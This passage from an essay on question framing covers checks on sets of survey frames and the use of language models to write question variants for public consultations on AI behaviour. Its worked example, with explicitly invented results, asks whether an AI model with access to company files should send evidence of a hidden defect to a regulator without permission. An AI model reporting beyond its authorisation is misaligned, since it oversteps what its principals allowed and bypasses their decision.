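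Renwick and Hazell also note that the Commission's reasoning seems to count against every yes-or-no question, since each names one option and makes it the positive answer. But all but six of the 264 referendums held in independent democracies since 1990 used that form. Scotland's question, "Should Scotland be an independent country?", used it without raising the same worries, although the testing was more extensive. Ipsos, in *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, describes interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with another 62. Renwick and Hazell suspect that "remain" caused the trouble in the European question because it implies a direction. If so, whether people find a question balanced depends on particular words, and a general formula for balanced questions will miss some of those words.

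### Checking a finished set

An organiser should publish the frames before collecting any answers, along with the weights, the default and the rule for combining results. This prevents the organiser from dropping a frame after seeing its result. It does not stop people from running private polls before they submit frames, as the opponent in the opening example did. In Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's work on presentation order, even limited knowledge of voters' preferences can let an organiser manipulate the result, which suggests that the information from such polls matters a great deal. A short deadline for submissions would leave less time for private polling, but would favour campaigns that had already done some.

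After the survey, the organiser can report what the result would have been with fewer frames. In the earlier median-frame example, "too little" got 23, 40, 48, 55 and 64 percent under the five frames. The average is 46 percent, so "too little" loses. The five frames can form 31 sets, which the next table groups by size.

| Frames used | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Sets in which "too little" wins |
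|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 64% | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 31.5% | 59.5% | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 37% | 55.7% | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 41.5% | 51.8% | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 46% | 46% | 0 of 1 |

"Too little" wins in ten of the 31 sets, and all ten leave out the frame that gave 23 percent. The verdict therefore depends on that frame, and a reader who knew this could examine whether it belongs in the set. The share of sets in which an answer wins is not a probability, because adding a few similar frames would change it.

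Some of these sets would be unreasonable, such as one with frames from only one side. Suppose opponents of spending wrote the frames that gave 23 and 40 percent, supporters wrote those that gave 55 and 64, and a panel wrote the remaining one. If each set must include at least one frame from each side, 18 sets remain, and "too little" wins in four of them.

Another check is to count how many new frames it would take to reverse the verdict. If *K* equally weighted frames average *m* percent, where *m* is below 50, and each new frame gives *u* percent, where *u* is above 50, the number of new frames has to exceed

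*K*(50 − *m*)/(*u* − 50).

In the example, two new frames would be enough to change the verdict if each gave 64 percent, as the most favourable existing one did, because the number needed only has to exceed 5 × 4/14, or 1.4. The verdict is therefore fragile. If the original average had been 38 percent, it would have taken five new frames. For the two marriage titles, it would take eleven more titles that performed like "Protect Marriage". When an option passes because it has a majority under every frame, one unfavourable frame is always enough to remove the verdict.

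Finally, an organiser might keep adding frames until the average stops moving. However, once there are many frames, each new one changes the average very little. If there are already 20 frames, one that differs from their average by 20 points moves it by less than a point. An organiser could therefore make the average look stable just by adding many frames, which are easy to write with a language model.

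A more informative check is whether new frames give results outside the range already seen. If an organiser draws frames at random from a large pool, the next result has a 2/(*K* + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the first *K*. That is one in three after five frames and one in ten after nineteen. If results from a different author's frames fall outside the range much more often, the first author's set was probably too narrow. The organiser should also fix this stopping rule in advance, because someone who can stop at any time can wait until their preferred side is ahead.

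### Who chooses the procedure

Somebody still has to choose between a panel, a lottery and an official tester, and that person may know which of them will help one side. A second panel could choose the procedure for the first, but then someone would have to choose how to select the second panel, a regress that Bartels's argument leads us to expect.

The regress matters less if each step leaves the designer with less influence. In the table, a designer who can choose any single frame can get support as low as 23 percent or as high as 64 percent. If the designer has to use at least four of the five frames, that range shrinks from 41 points to about 10. Dropping the frame that gave 23 percent would still reverse this result, but dropping any one frame could not reverse a result in which the five frames averaged 35 percent and none was more than 20 points from that average. These limits therefore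 protect clear results much better than close ones, and a close result should carry a warning that a different reasonable procedure might have reversed it.

Choosing the procedure before knowing the topic further reduces the designer's influence. The Electoral Commission already had a set method for assessing questions when it assessed the European question, its eleventh, so neither campaign could plausibly claim that the Commission had invented the method to defeat it. A city could do the same and also have separate bodies write, screen and count the frames, which would make a biased result harder to arrange unless the same council appointed all three.

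## Question variants written by language models for public input on AI

A language model, a program trained to produce text, can write hundreds of frames in minutes, while campaigners, officials and citizens' panels can each write only a few. The companies that develop these models have begun asking the public how the models should behave. An organiser who had a model write the frames would still decide what to ask it for and which versions to keep.

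### Why developers and governments ask

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argue that developers should not be the only ones deciding how language models behave, partly because the models tend to reflect the values of a limited part of society. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that there is little agreement on whom to trust with it.

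Rewording a consultation's questions does not change their subjects, so the choice of questions can matter as well as the wording. In autumn 2025, Canada's government gave the public 30 days to respond to a consultation on its AI strategy. According to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), three of the 26 questions concerned safety and public trust, while the rest covered subjects such as research, adoption and commercialisation. Critics launched their own consultation in January 2026, with suggested questions about how AI had affected people's lives.

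Answers to polls on AI may also depend heavily on which considerations a question raises. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report, describes a September 2026 poll that Public First conducted for Politico. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 percent supported a pause in developing more advanced models and 40 percent supported continuing. But on a separate question, nearly half said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Someone could consistently hold both views, but asking about a pause might well get a different answer if the question mentioned foreign competition.

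### What the main exercises asked

In 2023 Anthropic, an AI developer, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and to add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles, and participants added 1,127 more. The organisers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the starting statements made a material difference.

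The organisers sorted voters into two opinion groups and multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent agreement in both groups. A bare majority in both groups would have scored only about 0.25, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This scoring protects a minority of voters from being outvoted but doesn't correct for the effect of a statement's wording.

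The organisers also changed some wordings after the vote. They merged similar statements by hand and rewrote the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Nobody voted on the second version, and a person could want a chatbot to be respectful without wanting the most respectful reply available. Removing duplicates made sense for a list of principles, but it meant the organisers could no longer see whether two wordings of one idea would get different votes.

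In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected. For each prompt, they ranked four model-written replies and explained their ranking. OpenAI's model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec where the rankings differed, but did not check the final proposals with participants.

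Neither account describes putting the same question to people under several frames. OpenAI's four replies were the options, not variants of the question. No developer seems to have published a comparable exercise in 2026, though OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in public feedback. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three constitutions. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council would choose among finished documents, so the people who wrote them would control the wording.

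### A pipeline for one question

The moderators of the 2023 exercise removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. An assistant that can send email can report such activity, so the question is now practical.

The organiser first fixes the choice and its consequences. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's files and email finds strong evidence that the company is hiding a dangerous product defect. It can send the evidence to the safety regulator without permission or tell only the manager who assigned the task. The developer will write the winning option into its rules, and telling only the manager is the default. Every respondent reads this description and chooses between the same two answers.

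Next, the organiser asks a language model for, say, 60 variants of the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, expanded each survey question they used for training models into 25 variants with the same meaning. A prompt that requests only paraphrases will produce mostly equivalence frames, so the organiser should separately request variants that raise a consideration on each side. The organiser should also include the available answers in the prompt so that the variants fit them. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) requires paraphrases to fit the available answers, and researchers then assessed the output by hand.

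We invented the five variants below, along with their results.

| | Invented wording | Decision | "Send it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Should the assistant send the evidence to the regulator without permission? | Keep | 44% |
| B | Without permission, should the assistant pass the evidence to the regulator? | Group with A | 46% |
| C | Customers could be hurt while the defect stays secret. Should the assistant send the evidence to the regulator without permission? | Keep | 61% |
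| D | The assistant could have misread the files. Should it send the evidence to the regulator without permission? | Keep | 32% |
| E | The manager has refused to act. Should the assistant send the evidence to the regulator without permission? | Remove | – |

The organiser then removes variants that change the meaning. Variant E adds that a manager has refused to act, so "send it" would support a different rule, one that allows the assistant to report only after such a refusal. Added facts can change answers substantially. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a survey in 11 countries in which support for strict workplace rules on AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Those respondents were judging different situations, so the results do not show a framing effect.

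After grouping near-duplicates such as A and B, the organiser asks people on both sides to review all the variants, including the rejected ones. People who want the assistant to report might object that D casts doubt on good evidence, and their opponents might call C alarmist. Both variants stay because the remarks in C and D are true of the situation and don't change the consequences.

The organiser randomly assigns 2,400 people to the three remaining groups of variants, 800 to each, and divides the first group equally between A and B. Support for sending the evidence is 45 percent in that group, 61 percent under C and 32 percent under D. The cross-frame average is

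(45 + 61 + 32)/3 = 46 percent,

with a margin of error of about 2 points, so telling only the manager wins. Requiring a majority under every frame would give no verdict, and the default would lead to the same rule. The organiser publishes the result for each variant, the full list of variants and the reason for every removal.

The example also shows how much the filter can affect the result. If the organiser had removed D for being leading, the average would have been 53 percent and the assistant would report to the regulator. Removing C instead would have lowered the average to 38.5 percent.

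### Evidence from human respondents and reviewers

Very little evidence shows how people respond to model-written variants. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023), people answered variants of a depression questionnaire over two weeks. The variants remained valid and reliable, and participants generally found the questioning less repetitive than a control group did. But the researchers had to write careful prompts and review the output by hand. Changes in wording may also do more harm to a value question, because a question about what an assistant should do has a less definite answer than one about a person's recent mood.

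Other studies test models as reviewers, the role an automated filter would have. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 questions with deliberate flaws and seven established questions for comparison. The best method found 75 percent of the flaws with few false alarms, but the results depended on the prompt and the model. Reviewing a 20-question survey took under an hour and cost a few dollars. If 12 of 60 variants changed the meaning and a filter caught 75 percent of them, three would still reach respondents.

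*Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, by then an old model, with people at finding faults in 118 draft questions written by students. All used a standard checklist of 27 possible problems. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and an expert 12.1. The gap was especially large for sensitivity, where GPT-4 flagged 8 percent of possible problems and the expert 46 percent. Sensitivity problems include implying that one answer is socially acceptable, which a reviewer might find in variant C. Experts also disagree with each other, so some of the expert's flags may have been excessive.

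These results concern flaws in general. None of the studies measured how often a model's variants of a value question keep their meaning for respondents, or how many distinct considerations the variants raise, which matters because twenty-five fluent paraphrases may add no more than one new frame.

### Evidence from simulated respondents

Researchers test question variants much more often on language models that simulate respondents than on people. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) generated more than 40 million simulated answers and found that question structure significantly affected how well the answers matched those of people. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a political questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back. Models' answers to the two versions remained strongly related, but a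 2.125-point gap between one model's economic scores in Spanish and English almost disappeared after paraphrasing.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) offers more direct evidence on whether it matters which model writes the variants. The researchers measured political bias in nine models using statements reworded by GPT-4, then repeated the test with statements that Llama 3.1 reworded and they checked by hand. The results did not change drastically for most of the models. This is mildly reassuring, but people might react to a slant in wording that does not affect a model's answers, or the reverse.

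Simulated respondents cannot supply the final percentages. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced differences between survey conditions reasonably well but did not reproduce the spread of human answers. Asking the models to reason before answering narrowed the spread of their answers further.

No one seems to have tested on human respondents whether model-written questions on public issues favour one political side. Evidence from related tasks gives some reason for concern. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four families of models wrote "neutral" summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets, and the summaries differed by model in how closely they resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that mostly find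 a left-leaning bias, but criticises the methods of many, especially those that give models multiple-choice questionnaires. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a model's preference for a positive tone could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it.

### Whether machine generation removes designer bias

The best argument for having a language model write the variants is that no campaigner words them to win. A model can also write frames for people who have no organisation to write one for them. But the organiser still chooses the model, the prompt and the filter, and any slant those three share affects every variant.

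More variants do not remove a shared slant. Suppose the average effect of a model's wording differs between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the variants from any one model differ among themselves with a standard deviation of 10. If the organiser uses *K* variants from one model, the standard error from the choice of model and variants is

√(4² + 10²/*K*).

That is 4.5 points with 25 variants and 4.1 with 100. It never falls below 4, however many variants the model writes.

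Using several models helps if their slants are independent. Twenty-five variants from each of four models would reduce the error to about 2.2 points. But if the models share three-quarters of the variance in their slant, the error is about 3.7 points, little better than with one model. Some overlap is likely. On the 30 questions that Roberts and colleagues gave to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it agreed with GPT-4 on 83 percent of decisions, while the two models agreed with experts on 69 percent. The models remained closer to each other than to the experts after adjusting for chance agreement. Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained on another's output picked up that model's value preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Even models from different companies may therefore not have fully independent slants.

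Publishing the prompt lets critics rerun it and look for slanted instructions, but it doesn't stop an organiser from running the prompt fifty times and keeping the batch that best helps their side. Simulated respondents could make that selection easier. If the finding in *Beyond Averages* extends to value questions, models may be too inaccurate to replace a survey but accurate enough to predict which variants help one side. An organiser can guard against this by announcing the prompt and the exact model in advance, publishing everything the model writes and drawing the final variants by public lottery.

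Letting people veto variants catches other problems. In the Welsh referendum research, people were better at criticising wordings than at suggesting new ones, so it seems reasonable to have a model write the variants and people review them. OpenAI's own work also supports keeping people involved. A researcher reading participants' comments inferred that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But if all 60 variants about the hidden defect ignored the employees who might lose their jobs, a veto would not add that consideration, so reviewers also need the right to submit frames.

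The conflict of interest is greatest when a developer's model writes questions about the developer's own rules. A developer that sells assistants to businesses might lose customers if those assistants reported them to regulators. Its model may also have learned from the current rules to describe reporting as a breach of trust, so the variants could favour those rules without anyone intending it. In OpenAI's exercise, the company chose the prompts and compared people's rankings with its own model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training probably influenced this interpretation, and that a different model could give different results. The 80 percent agreement therefore partly reflects how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec.

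An organiser could test for this conflict by randomly assigning people to questions by different authors. One group of 1,000 people would answer 25 variants written by the developer's model, and another group of 1,000 would answer 25 written by an outside author using the same instructions. If results for variants by the same author have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of more than about 7 points between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller slant could go undetected and still decide a close result, so the developer would do better to let someone else write and filter the questions about its own rules.
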